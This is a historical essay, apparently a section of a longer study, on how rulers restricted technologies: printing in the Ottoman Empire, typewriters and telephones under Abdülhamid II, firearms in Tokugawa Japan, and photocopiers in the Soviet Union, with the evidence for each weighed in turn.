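Muslims could also buy imported books in Arabic. In October 1588 Sultan Murad III issued an order protecting two Italian merchants named Bandini, who imported printed works in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. People had been breaking open their shipments and taking the goods for little or no payment. Murad told his officials to let the merchants trade safely and to make buyers pay the proper price. Sabev writes that the books had angered local Muslims, but the English translation of the order contains no religious objection, and the offence it describes looks more like robbery.

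The Medici press in Rome printed Murad's order at the back of its 1594 Arabic edition of Euclid. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* dates the edition to 1494, which must be a slip, since Murad took the throne in 1574 and the press began work in 1584. The paper also treats the order as permission to sell this book, but Murad issued it six years before the book was printed, and the order covers the merchants' trade in general.

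### What Müteferrika was allowed to print

Müteferrika's partner was Said Efendi, who had gone to Paris in 1720 with his father, the Ottoman ambassador. The two men applied with an essay on the benefits of printing, and Sultan Ahmed III granted their request in the summer of 1727. In his decree, the sultan recalled how many books Muslims had lost in the Mongol invasions and in the fall of Muslim Spain, and complained that copyists had grown careless. He compared printing to striking coins and said it would turn one volume into several thousand accurate ones. He did not mention lifting an earlier ban. This is some evidence against such a ban, because a sultan reversing a death penalty had some reason to explain himself. It is not conclusive, since an old order would have lapsed anyway.

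The permission covered dictionaries and works on history, medicine, astronomy, geography, travel and logic. It left out religious law, commentary on the Koran, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. According to the decree, the applicants themselves had proposed these exceptions. They may have known that the court would refuse religious books, or they may have had no interest in them; Sabev treats the question as open.

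Ahmed also had a fatwa, a formal legal opinion, from the empire's chief religious authority. It held that holy law permitted a skilled printer to make exact copies of dictionaries and scientific works, provided that several educated people checked the proofs. The sultan then appointed the judges of Istanbul, Salonica and Galata and the head of a dervish lodge to check them. These men could also have used the role to censor books, but the decree gives accuracy as the reason for the checks.

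Between 1729 and 1742 the press issued seventeen works in twenty-two volumes, 12,500 copies in all, or about 735 per title. The first was an Arabic–Turkish dictionary. Most of the others were histories, but they also included a geography of the world, a book on magnetism and a Turkish grammar in French. İstanbul Tarihi reports that the books sold poorly. Two former judges took over the business in 1747 but produced only a second edition of the dictionary before they gave up. In the early 1780s an official named Raşid Efendi restored the equipment and published chronicles and a grammar. He lost money on them and agreed to print three more books only if the state paid.

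If rulers had long kept printing from an eager public, Müteferrika's press should have done better once they allowed it. In *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Ayalon calls the venture an accident in surroundings that were not ready for it, and dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century.

### Four explanations for the delay

Weak demand is the explanation with the best evidence from the period. Antoine Galland, the French translator of the *Arabian Nights*, saw an Istanbul bookseller try for a long time, without success, to sell a handsome copy of Avicenna's medical *Canon* printed in Rome. Manuscripts of the same work did sell, though the bookseller charged much more for them. An inventory made in Florence in the eighteenth century shows that the Medici press still had 810 copies of the Avicenna, 1,129 of an Arabic geography and 1,967 of the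 Euclid, which had been in store for more than a century.

Galland's account of the bookseller also shows that readers preferred manuscripts. Arabic letters join up and change shape within a word, which makes them hard to set in type, and European printers who did not know the language filled their books with errors. Copyists already supplied what students needed. The preference was stronger for the Koran, since Muslims valued its handwritten form as well as its words. Well into the nineteenth century, Ottoman officials confiscated imported printed Korans or sent them back, and an official document of 1872 still described printing and selling them as forbidden. The first officially approved edition appeared in 1874 and was printed by lithography, which reproduces handwriting.

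Müteferrika's sales, however, provide very little evidence of what an unrestricted press could have sold. Leber observes that Jews, Armenians and Greeks in the empire chiefly wanted religious and prayer books from their printers, and Müteferrika could not print the Muslim equivalents. His sales reflect demand for dictionaries and histories among a small educated class.

Scribes certainly had an interest in keeping printers out, and Marsigli heard this reason from Turks. But the numbers are unreliable. Marsigli counted 90,000 copyists in the capital, while İstanbul Tarihi gives 80,000 for all Ottoman lands and 6,000 for Istanbul. It also says that an attempt to start a press under Mehmed IV (1648–1687) failed when religious scholars warned that scribes would suffer, but adds that nobody can verify the story. Rebels in the Istanbul revolt of 1730 left Müteferrika's press alone, which would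 be surprising if thousands of ruined copyists had been among them.

Coşgel and colleagues model the only explanation that involves the regime-control motive, which is that the sultan feared for the legitimacy religious scholars gave him. Their argument does not depend on the decrees of 1485 and 1515, because they describe heavy regulation of all texts in Arabic characters rather than a death penalty. It does require that the ruler obstructed people who would otherwise have printed, and the evidence for that is ibn Pekuda's letter, Marsigli's account of businessmen who were refused, and the reports of a few travellers. The Aleppo press and Murad's order count against any rule as broad as the one they describe.

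The scholars' own part in printing also fits the theory poorly. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) documents that they checked Müteferrika's books, took over his press after his death, and supplied the first director of the Imperial Press of 1797, a professor at a religious college. Coşgel and colleagues could reply that the sultan relied less on the scholars by then, but Ahmed III took care to get their chief's approval in writing, so he evidently still thought he needed it.

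The theory can still explain the limits set in 1727. The state allowed dictionaries to be printed but not law, theology or the Koran, which left the scholars in charge of the texts on which their authority rested. This is close to the partial restriction in Coşgel and colleagues' model. But reverence for handwritten texts would have led to the same exceptions, and a prudent applicant would have left the same subjects out of his request. For the two centuries before 1727, there may have been no policy for the theory to explain.

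The evidence that sultans restricted printing to keep power is especially weak for the older period. Paul Rycaut, a seventeenth-century English diplomat, did explicitly attribute this motive to them. In explaining what he called the barbarous ignorance of the Turks to English readers, he wrote that the sultans absolutely prohibited printing because it might encourage a subtlety of learning "dangerous to the grosseness of their Government". But he was wrong about the absolute prohibition, and he cited no Ottoman who had given that reason.

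### Abdülhamid II's controls

The text of the printing rules survives from the reign of Abdülhamid II (1876–1909). In June 1888 Straus, the American envoy in Constantinople, sent Washington a translation of a new law on printing offices with his dispatch *Mr. Straus to Mr. Bayard*. Anyone who wanted to open a press had to submit a sketch of his life and a list of the languages he meant to print in. The police investigated him, and he signed a pledge to print nothing "invasive of the sacred rights of his Imperial Majesty, the Sultan". Each book then needed its own authorisation from the ministry of public instruction.

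Other articles required printers to supply specimens of all their typefaces, which would have helped the police trace an anonymous pamphlet. They had to keep the composing room latched during working hours and could have no door or window opening into the building next door. Typefounders, booksellers and street sellers needed licences too. All this is selective restriction, as in sixteenth-century France, and the pledge states whom the law protects about as openly as a law is likely to.

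Yosmaoğlu (2003), who worked mainly from the state archives, treats censorship in these years as a means of political control. She notes that officials banned books and periodicals without ever using the word "censor" in their correspondence.

The Ottoman government feared that typewriters would replace printing presses, which needed a licence. In 1907 customs officers at Trebizond held up two machines on their way to Persia. Leishman (1907), the American ambassador, explained in *Ambassador Leishman to the Secretary of State* that the machines wrote in Arabic-Turkish characters and so broke regulations meant to stop people from publishing "revolutionary literature". Like Rycaut, Leishman was a foreigner, but he was reporting the reasons for a rule he had just dealt with. The dispute was already over, and he had nothing to gain by making the Ottomans look bad.

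A newspaper report of July 1901, *No Typewriters for Turkey*, gives the slightly different reason that typing, unlike handwriting, does not reveal its author, so anybody could type sedition without risk. The two reasons are compatible, and both concern what subjects might write against the government.

The Remington company told Washington in September 1908 that the ban had at first covered every typewriter. Its letter, enclosed in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to Ambassador Leishman* (1908), dates the ban to just after the Armenian massacres, which would mean the 1890s, but the 1901 newspaper treats it as new. After eighteen months of protests from the American and British embassies, the Ottoman government let in machines with Roman letters but continued to exclude Arabic and Armenian ones. Merchants could use a machine that typed French, but it was nearly useless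 for stirring up a crowd in Anatolia. An undated American newspaper item, *Sway of the Typewriter*, reports that Baghdad nevertheless had twenty Arabic machines.

The telephone ban was much stricter. *Osmanlı Devleti’nde İletişim Araçlarının Kontrolü* (Bingül, 2020) traces its history through the Ottoman archives. The first line is said to have opened in Istanbul in 1881, with four telephones in the offices of postal and telegraph directors. The government removed it in 1886 and banned telephones until 1908. Because the ban removed the state's own telephones as well as private ones, it comes closer to a strict ban than any other Ottoman case discussed here. But officials tolerated telephones on the semi-autonomous island of Samos, and the Ottoman Bank and a railway company used them without permission.

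The reasons in the files are mixed. Officials wrote that telephones could serve secret dealings and cause "many evils", and in March 1908 they wrote that telephones must not reach seditious people. They also worried a good deal about precedent. If one foreign merchant in İzmir could run a wire from his house to his factory, they feared, every other merchant and embassy would ask for the same, and the state would lose control of the service. They pointed out that European governments ran their telephone services themselves. György Klapka, a Hungarian general, said most bluntly that Abdülhamid looked at the telephone in terms of protecting his own rule. But the government had turned down Klapka's application for a telephone concession, and Bingül suspects that this influenced his opinion.

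The Ottomans' treatment of the telegraph supports the political reading. They had adopted it quickly, from 1855, and used it to send orders to provincial governors and to receive complaints against them. Operators in state offices handled the messages, whereas two people on a private telephone line could talk without a state operator or a written record.

This time, demand was clear. Merchants, bankers, missionaries and consuls kept applying for telephones and smuggled them when refused. In 1892 the government sent warnings to more than twenty provinces and districts and threatened customs officers with the severest punishment if they let a telephone through. One crate arrived in Istanbul addressed to a provincial governor who said he had ordered nothing. Missionaries packed telephones among supplies for chemistry lessons. The Russian consulate in Jerusalem used one for six years before anyone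 noticed.

Treaties with the European powers made enforcement even harder. The government could not legally confiscate foreigners' telephones, so it stored them at an arsenal and paid the owners for them at their value. This encouraged merchants to import more, and by 1903 officials were sending telephones back instead of paying for them.

Even so, the ban worked in the sense that there was no public telephone network. Istanbul got its first public lines in 1911, when Paris had had thousands of subscribers for almost thirty years. The comparison with Paris somewhat overstates the ban's effect, because telephones were still rare in many places where no ruler feared them. In 1900, an Ottoman magazine reported 113 telephones for every 10,000 people in Sweden, 7 in France and 1 in Japan.

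These restrictions did not keep Abdülhamid in power. In July 1908 the Young Turks, a movement of officers and exiles, forced him to restore the constitution, and he lost his throne the following year. On 5 September 1908 the American consul in Trebizond reported that anyone could freely import presses, type, duplicating machines and typewriters, including those with Arabic characters, and that newspapers were starting up all over the country. The speed of the change is evidence that the restrictions had been political, since neither the machines nor the country's religion had changed over the summer. The new government was more careful with telephones, installing them in its own offices first and requiring everyone else to get a licence.

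## Gun registers and village records: firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a weapon it knew how to make and use. Most English-language accounts rely on one short book, *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back*, a review by the historian Watt (1979), outlines its story. Portuguese sailors brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths soon copied them. By 1575 one side in a battle had 10,000 gunners, and some twenty years later the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea. From 1603 the new Tokugawa government made gunmaking a monopoly and permitted very little of it. According to Perrin, the Japanese then went back to swords, spears and bows until Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853.

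In Perrin's account, as Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted, guns all but disappeared "without ever being officially proscribed". According to another review, RAIN's *Giving Up the Bomb*, Tokugawa Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, took control of the making and buying of guns, then ordered fewer and fewer while still paying gunsmiths who made none. The main reason Perrin gave was that the samurai, the hereditary warriors, objected to a weapon that let a farmer kill them. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists other reasons he gave, including contempt for Western culture and Japan's reputation as a country nobody could invade.

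Perrin told the story because he hoped for nuclear disarmament. He conceded that Japan offered "no exact analogy" to the nuclear problem, but he thought it proved that progress is "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop". Watt doubted that a closed feudal country in a long peace could prove anything so general.

Historians of Japan raise a more basic objection: the Japanese kept their guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reviews the Japanese research, most of it published since the 1980s, and finds no archival support for Perrin's thesis. The Nippon Foundation essay complains that specialists dismissed him over "a few minor factual errors", but whether people had guns is central to his thesis. The story survives partly because it suits both sides of the American gun debate. Supporters of gun control present Japan as a success, while the gun-rights advocate David Kopel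 argues that such a policy needed a dictatorship.

### The Sword Hunt of 1588

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took power, issued the best-known decree, the Sword Hunt edict of 1588. It forbade farmers in every province to have swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms or any other weapons. According to the translation in Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*, he explained that if farmers kept weapons, the annual rent would be harder to collect and uprisings could start. He said officials would melt the swords into nails and bolts for a great statue of the Buddha, so farmers would benefit in the next life too.

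Hideyoshi said in this edict that he wanted his subjects' weapons because armed subjects were harder to tax and more likely to rebel. Few rulers have stated so openly that they restricted a technology to keep power. Historians have the text of the edict, unlike that of the supposed Ottoman decrees against printing.

His officials did much less about guns than the edict demanded. Enomoto points out that the edict's second article mentions only swords and short swords, and that other orders let farmers keep guns for use against boars, deer, bears and monkeys. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, the authorities seem to have forbidden people to fire guns, but not to own them. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026) gives two lists of what officials collected. In Kaga province they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. A 1590 list from Senboku has 26 guns and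 nearly 3,000 blades.

Galindo García thinks it more likely that officials had no survey telling them who owned a gun than that the countryside had few guns to collect, since later governments did find guns in villages. Hunters already had some by then. Murakami (村上), in *猟師鉄砲の地域格差*, a study of hunters' guns in northern Japan, cites a letter about an incident in 1573, when soldiers of the warlord Uesugi Kenshin heard shots in the mountains and feared an enemy attack, then found that the shots came from hunters.

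Enomoto concludes that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to separate warriors from farmers, and that wearing two swords became the visible mark of a warrior. This aim differed from disarming the countryside, but it also helped him keep power. Once only warriors could openly go about armed for war, doing so made a farmer a rebel.

### How many guns villagers had

Some lords wanted villagers to be armed. In 1633 Hosokawa Tadatoshi, lord of the Kumamoto domain in the south-west, ordered ordinary farmers to carry short swords and village headmen to carry both long and short swords, with penalties for anyone who did not. Enomoto reports that Tadatoshi's surveys found 1,630 guns in villages in some major parts of the domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. The number rose by a third during years when, according to Perrin, the Japanese were abandoning guns.

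The most serious revolt of the Tokugawa period came between those two surveys. In 1637 an estimated 14,000 farmers rose against their lords in the Shimabara and Karatsu domains, not far from Kumamoto. Many of them were good shots because they hunted vermin. The government sent some 120,000 men with cannon and killed nearly all the rebels and their families, an estimated 37,000 people. The lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from the few rebels left in his territory. The shogunate then removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the weapons back. The shogunate let him do this a year after the war, which suggests it did not see village guns as the main danger.

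Later counts also found many guns in villages. In 1745 the 955 households in the mountain district of Shiiba had 436 hunting guns, and by 1836 the district had 586. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, farmers had more than 1,000 guns and the domain's warriors only 200. Enomoto also compares the 158 authorised guns that farmers in Mibu had in 1863 with the 80 that the lord had to keep ready for the shogun's wars in 1633, but these figures are 230 years apart.

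Nobody knows how many guns there were in Tokugawa Japan. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia of Japanese history, repeats an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 in circulation at any one time. The historian David Howell warns that this estimate is based on the number of samurai, so it could be far too low. Galindo García's figures for just two domains, Owari and Kishū, add up to almost 21,000 village guns, so the claim that guns disappeared is false.

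### How the authorities controlled them

The shogunate began by regulating how farmers used weapons. An ordinance of 1610 forbade them to use bows, spears or firearms in disputes over land and water, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. The threat seems to have worked. Enomoto cites records of villages that had hundreds of weapons but did not fight their neighbours because they feared the government's response.

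Rules on ownership followed, at first region by region. Galindo García lists confiscations in several provinces between 1632 and 1647. In 1657 the shogunate limited guns in the Kantō, the region around Edo (now Tokyo), to hunting and protecting crops. In 1661 it told lords there to license hunters and take away other guns, and in 1675 it had to repeat the order. Its main worry was that rōnin, samurai who had lost their masters, would get guns and form gangs. The worry was partly about public safety, but rōnin had also taken part in plots and revolts against the government.

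The shogunate set national rules under the fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi. An order of 1687 let villages throughout Japan keep guns on certain conditions and told lords and officials to confiscate the rest, according to a University of Tokyo entrance examination reprinted in *東大日本史のみかた 51〔問題編〕* (2023). Two years later the shogunate explained that people could fire if animals were ruining their crops or endangering lives or livestock. *加賀藩領における鉄砲改めと狩猟・鳥獣害* (Andō 安藤, 2023) reports the historian Tsukamoto Manabu's argument that the government had hoped soldiers would deal with the animals, but had to leave some guns with farmers because the soldiers could not manage it. Tsukamoto also thought that the domains first learned how many guns they had from the national survey, though Hosokawa had counted his half a century earlier.

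Tsunayoshi had motives besides order. His famous laws of compassion protected animals, and his officials generally expected farmers to scare boars with blanks. After he died in 1709, the shogunate let farmers use live ammunition, and in the 1720s it encouraged them to borrow guns. The shogunate would not have done so if it had regarded these guns mainly as a means of revolt.

Galindo García also shows how surveys of this kind sorted village guns by use:

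| Domain | Hunting | Scaring animals | Self-defence | Confiscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto | 87 | 439 | 14 | 500 |
| Owari | 1,478 | 1,302 | not given | 3,080 |
| Kishū | 3,983 | 3,011 | not given | 8,013 |
| Tōdō | 1,714 | 15 | 37 | not given |
| Tsushima | 883 | 0 | 0 | not given |

The Matsumoto figures add up to 1,040, which fits Enomoto's total for 1687, so the thousand guns she cites against Perrin include 500 that officials took away. Officials in Owari and Kishū also confiscated more than half of the guns there. Enomoto is right that farmers still had plenty of guns afterwards, and in Matsumoto they still had more than the warriors. But she describes the Tokugawa rules as mainly about who could carry weapons, especially swords, and these confiscations went well beyond that.

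The law treated guns that passed the survey as farm equipment. According to Samurai Archives' summary of Howell's account, officials classed physically identical matchlocks as either hunting guns or scaring guns, and each gun kept its label for generations. Hunters could own their guns, while farmers' guns nominally belonged to the lord, who lent them out by the season or the year. Many farm families kept them at home anyway. The Gunma Prefectural Archives' *教材活用史料詳細カード 10* describes a 1789 return in which officials in the village of Haneo told the shogun's intendant that they no longer had any guns, because a flood of debris had carried them off when Mount Asama erupted in 1783. In that region, people paid a fee to borrow a hunting gun and could not pass it on, even to a son.

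Villages handled most of the day-to-day gun control. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year but lost it to a more trustworthy neighbour because the village thought him selfish. Villagers sealed guns that were no longer in use and reported repairs so that the domain could update its register. This selective restriction worked fairly well for most of the period, but the registers missed many guns. In 1839, officials in the village of Sanbagawa, north-west of Edo, counted 94 guns a week before an inspection, then found six more when they counted again.

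### Gunsmiths and the roads to Edo

The shoguns were more obviously protecting their own power when they restricted what the lords could buy, and Perrin's account is correct on this part. Many lords had fought against Ieyasu before 1603 and still had armies. According to Galindo García, in 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. Gunsmiths there could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without telling the shogunate. They received a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not look for other customers.

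Other towns made guns despite the monopoly. Sakai, near Osaka, made about 290 a year in the 1620s and 2,500 a year in the 1660s, with a peak of 3,883 in 1653. Its output therefore rose for half a century after the decline Perrin describes had supposedly begun. It had collapsed by about 1700, although Galindo García gives two figures for those years, about 500 and fewer than 50. His figures for Nagahama are also ambiguous. He reports 387 guns between 1625 and 1673 and 284 between 1706 and 1714. Output fell if these are yearly quotas, but rose from about 8 guns a year to about 32 if they are totals.

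Some gunsmiths closed and others stayed in business. The Inoue family of Sakai left an archive of more than 20,000 items, including a gun register of 1752, which Yabuta (藪田, 2024) introduces in *堺鉄炮鍛冶井上関右衛門家所蔵資料選「メーカーの銃砲史」１ 宝暦二年「鉄炮御断控」*. The shogunate did not let Sakai's gunsmiths take private commissions until 1746, and by then village smiths had taken over much of the trade.

Guards also stopped people from bringing guns into Edo. The shogunate had 53 checkpoints on the main roads, the last set up in 1686. According to PBS's *Guard*, the guards looked for guns being smuggled in and for lords' wives and daughters trying to get out. Lords had to spend alternate years in Edo and leave their families there as hostages. A lord planning a revolt would want guns in the city and his family out of it, so the searches were probably meant to prevent revolts. Samurai Archives adds that the shogunate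 abolished the checkpoints and the alternate residence system at the same time in the nineteenth century, which suggests that they served the same purpose.

### Did gun technology stand still?

Perrin's account of technology is better supported. The basic Japanese gun was much the same in 1850 as in 1550, whereas European armies had switched from the matchlock, which the shooter fires with a smouldering cord, to the flintlock, which makes its own spark. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, and in 1721 a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune. Japanese gunsmiths occasionally made them, but the matchlock remained standard into the nineteenth century, perhaps partly because it had less recoil. Gunsmiths did make finer and more ornate guns, as well as some handguns and small cannon.

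The shoguns' rules explain part of this. Gunsmiths have a harder time improving a product if they cannot share their methods or choose their customers. Galindo García cites Tsukamoto's finding that production fell most sharply in the years up to 1673 and from 1688 to 1704. The first drop followed the new restrictions in the Kantō, and the second followed the national survey. By then the country had been at peace for decades, so the end of the civil wars cannot account for the timing.

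Peace better explains why the guns did not improve in quality, which is a separate question from how many there were. The last campaign of the civil wars ended in 1615, and after the revolt of 1637–38 Japan had no major war for two centuries. Farmers wanted something loud enough to frighten a boar, which the old matchlock already was, and warriors wanted handsome guns for parades. Neither group had much reason to pay for a weapon that fired faster or worked in the rain.

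Interest in new weapons also returned while the old rules were still in force. In 1809 Satō Nobuhiro designed new types of shell. The scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued in 1825 that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan wrote a critical assessment of Edo's coastal defences. These men were worried about foreigners, which suggests that the lack of an enemy had held back innovation more than the gun laws had. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the shoguns helped keep the peace by limiting foreign contact and controlling the lords.

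### Why the arrangement held

Warriors accepted the rules partly because they kept their own guns. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro 2012) describes a painted screen of a 1642 procession in which the shogun's heir travels to a shrine with ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers. In the 1820s a Dutch trader watched the governor of Nagasaki set out on a hunt with so many guns that it looked to him like a military inspection. Shooting became a recognised martial art, with its own schools and secret scrolls. None of this fits Perrin's idea that samurai wanted to be rid of guns. They objected to other people using guns as weapons of war. The rules on village guns also did not weaken any lord's army, unlike the controls on gunsmiths.

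Lords and farmers also refrained from shooting at each other. Farmers protesting high taxes sometimes brought guns, but they fired them as signals. They usually wanted to bargain with their lord, not overthrow him. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to fire on protesters unless the protesters fired too. Enomoto, following the historians Fujiki Hisashi and Takei Kōichi, describes an informal agreement between the two sides. Lords kept to it partly because they feared punishment but largely because they would have lost their legitimacy by shooting farmers. Galindo García adds the more selfish reason that a lord could hide a small riot from Edo but not a battle.

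Farmers also needed weapons less, because domains now dealt with the bandits and hostile neighbours that villages had once fought themselves. The habit of restraint seems to have extended to private quarrels. Accounts of the period describe many fist fights and deaths by the sword, but according to Samurai Archives there is no record of anyone shooting someone in a street brawl.

None of this would have been safe with a strong enemy nearby. Japan had withdrawn from Korea in the 1590s, and by 1641 the shogunate had expelled the Portuguese and confined the Dutch to a small island at Nagasaki. For the next two centuries, Japan did not have to use its old matchlocks against a foreign army. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the external threat was close to zero, so blocking new weapons carried almost no risk for the ruler. The shoguns could weaken the lords' armies, and let their own weapons fall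 behind, without inviting conquest.

### How the arrangement ended

Control in the villages was weakening before the Americans came. In the early nineteenth century more people lost their land, and some joined gangs that extorted money and food from villages. The shogunate forbade farmers to practise shooting and searched for unregistered guns, finding them in 498 Kantō villages. Most were ordinary farm guns whose owners had not completed the paperwork. According to Howell, people did not clearly regard village guns as weapons until the 1840s. Villages formed armed patrols against the gangs, and officials who had once forbidden this began to encourage it. In 1864 Sanbagawa promised the authorities two hunters and twelve farmers with guns.

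Foreign pressure ended the shoguns' control over the lords. After Perry's visit in 1853, the government saw that its weapons would not keep out a Western navy, and it began to rearm. But Tokugawa Nariaki, a senior member of the ruling family, could not get the money. The shogunate could not defend the country without arming the lords, so it had to let the domains buy modern weapons themselves, which it had spent two and a half centuries trying to prevent. Satsuma and Chōshū, old enemies of the Tokugawa, were among the domains that armed, and they led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

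The new government also kept guns. Its 1872 rules required owners of military-style firearms to get a licence and register them, but exempted hunting guns. Enomoto traces Japan's present strict law to the American-led occupation after 1945, when the Allies ordered the government to collect weapons from the whole population. By March 1946 the government had collected 384,212 hunting guns and almost 900,000 Japanese swords.

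## Rules, archives and testimony: copying machines in the Soviet Union

The Soviet government checked texts before anyone could publish them. Within days of taking power in 1917, the Bolsheviks issued a Decree on the Press, in which they called their opponents' newspapers "no less dangerous at such moments than bombs and machine guns" (quoted in Siddiqi, *The materiality of secrets*, 2023). From 1922 an agency known as Glavlit listed what could not appear in print. An author needed a censor's approval and then a printing house, and the state controlled both.

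The Xerox 914, the first copier that office workers found easy to use, came out in 1959 and made a copy in under seven seconds, according to *For Your Eyes Only*, an article by the American copier dealer Cobb Technologies. At that speed, one person could copy a 200-page book in about 23 minutes. People who copied samizdat on a typewriter with carbon paper got about four copies from each typing. At eight pages an hour, a typist would need 25 hours to make four copies of the same book, or more than six hours per copy. The photocopier was about sixteen times as fast, and anyone could use it.

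### Fridkin's machine

Vladimir Fridkin finished his physics degree in Moscow in 1952 but could not find research work because he was Jewish. He took a job at a small institute for printing equipment and built a photocopier there, probably in 1953. The journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan made his story well known in *The Red Web* (2015), whose first chapter appears in Keren's *Free Chapter of The Red Web*. They write that a minister came to see the machine and ordered a factory in Chisinau, in Soviet Moldova, to mass-produce it. In 1955 Fridkin moved to the Institute of Crystallography and took his own machine with him. For two years, colleagues came to his room every day to copy articles from foreign journals.

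In 1957 a woman from the institute's KGB section, with whom he often drank tea, told him she had to take the machine away and destroy it. He asked whether she knew it was the first in the country. She did, but said his visitors could use it to copy "prohibited materials". The machine ended up in pieces on a dump, except for one shiny plate, which the institute's women used as a mirror in their restroom.

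Fridkin told the story himself in 2015, in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Vladimir Fridkin*. He described the woman as the person in charge of the institute's room for secret work and did not mention a KGB order. Such rooms answered to the KGB as well as to the director, so the KGB may well have given the order, but neither version includes a document that proves it. Both versions seem to come from Fridkin, so they do not confirm each other.

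His memory was not perfect. In *The Red Web* he gets the idea from an article by the American inventor Chester Carlson, but in the interview he said he had known nothing of Carlson's work. He called his machine the first of its kind in the world, although Carlson had made a copy in 1938 and an American company was selling copiers by 1949. He also said the woman was worried because Solzhenitsyn's manuscripts were circulating at the time, but they did not circulate until the 1960s. The main events are the same in both versions, but these slips are a reason not to rely on the exact words of a conversation he recalled almost sixty years later.

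Soldatov and Borogan write that the government destroyed the copier "because it threatened to spread information beyond the control of those who ruled" (quoted in Aftergood's 2015 review, *The Red Web*). This is their interpretation. The woman's reported remark supports it, but she was talking about a single machine in an unguarded room.

The government did not try to suppress photocopying as a technology. Fridkin's *Photoelectrets and the formation of a latent electro-photographic image* (1958) set out the physics behind it in a journal of the Academy of Sciences. The journal had received the paper in May 1957, the year he lost the machine. Another leading journal later printed his conference report, *Symposium on physical fundamentals of the electrophotographic process* (1961). The Chisinau factory kept making copiers for a few more years. Soldatov and Borogan concede its machines were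 not very good, and Fridkin said the Americans soon had much better ones. In the 1960s the government bought Western copiers for important offices, including those of the KGB.

### Permits, secret departments and locked rooms

Soviet police were already licensing duplicating machines well before the photocopier. Russia's National Guard (2019) describes the system in a history of police licensing during the Second World War, which cites the state archives. An institution needed a permit to open a printing shop or to acquire type, printing equipment or a duplicating machine, which was then usually a stencil or spirit duplicator. The same police section issued permits for guns, explosives and poisons, and registered carrier pigeons.

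The police kept count of the institutions that used such machines and inspected each of them about once a year:

| | Institutions with duplicating machines, 1 January | Inspections during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 8,164 | 8,459 |
| 1943 | 6,821 | 7,664 |
| 1944 | 6,477 | not given |

These figures are good evidence that officials enforced a selective restriction. Thousands of institutions could legally copy documents, but they had to report their machines to the police and let inspectors in.

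A second set of rules applied inside the workplace. In March 1948 the government issued a 47-page manual on protecting state secrets, which Siddiqi studied. It required every enterprise to have a secret department that reported to the director and was in direct contact with the state security ministry, the forerunner of the KGB. From 1965 these departments were called First Departments. Using KGB and government files, Lezina shows in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* that the departments received, registered, copied, distributed and stored all secret documents. An employee could get a secret paper only from the department's staff, and only with a security clearance. Typists who worked on secret papers also needed clearances. The departments existed in bakeries and meat plants as well as in weapons factories.

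The manual grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987. It was top secret, so most people subject to the rules could not look them up. Siddiqi notes the same problem with Glavlit's lists of forbidden information. People who did not know what was on the lists assumed that more was secret than was the case.

These manuals covered secret documents, which did not include samizdat novels or articles from American physics journals. Cobb Technologies mentions separate official "instructions on procedures of printing non-classified documentation", but gives no date or number for them. Most of the evidence about the copying of ordinary papers therefore comes from people's memories.

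Accounts of how Soviet workplaces controlled copying machines agree fairly well. Soldatov and Borogan write that offices kept their few imported copiers locked up, and that in many factories and institutes a special employee ran the machine while the KGB kept watch. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, a first-hand account from 1987, describes six Xerox machines in a back room of a Soviet newspaper. Anyone who wanted a copy needed signed permission from the head of the editorial office, who looked through the pages first. *Soviet Communism*, an anonymous page on a hobby history website, repeats a visitor's description of a research institute in the 1980s. Staff there needed a slip signed by their boss and countersigned by the director, and an elderly woman sat by the copier all day to check that they had one. The hobby page would be weak evidence on its own, but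 its description closely matches the newspaper account.

Some people who lived under these rules thought them sensible. Borogan told Little Atoms, a British magazine, that her parents, who were engineers, had fully accepted that a fax machine belonged behind a locked door. Her mother explained that otherwise somebody could use it to send abuse to a ministry.

### Fear of forgers, spies and readers

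Officials had several reasons to watch copying machines, but during the war the police worried mostly about forgery. Food was rationed, and criminals stole ration cards and type from printing shops or printed their own cards. In 1943 the police recruited 230 informers in the shops that printed ration cards, and 192 people faced charges. The National Guard, a security service writing about its own predecessors, might prefer to remember them as pursuing forgers, but stolen ration cards were a real problem when food was short.

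Copiers also made spying easier. TechRadar's *The CIA’s most ridiculous Cold War spy weapon was a Xerox photocopier* retells the story of a repairman who serviced the Xerox machine in the Soviet embassy in Washington in the early 1960s. According to Cobb Technologies, the CIA had him install a hidden camera that photographed every copied page. The CIA has never confirmed this. If it is true and the KGB found out, Soviet officials had one more reason to guard copiers, but by then they had already been licensing duplicators for two decades.

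Neither reason explains what happened to Fridkin. His machine was in a crystallography laboratory, where nobody would print ration cards, and his institute did no secret research. According to both his accounts, the woman was worried about forbidden reading matter. Regime control fits his case better than the other motives, though the evidence for it is his memory of what a minor official said.

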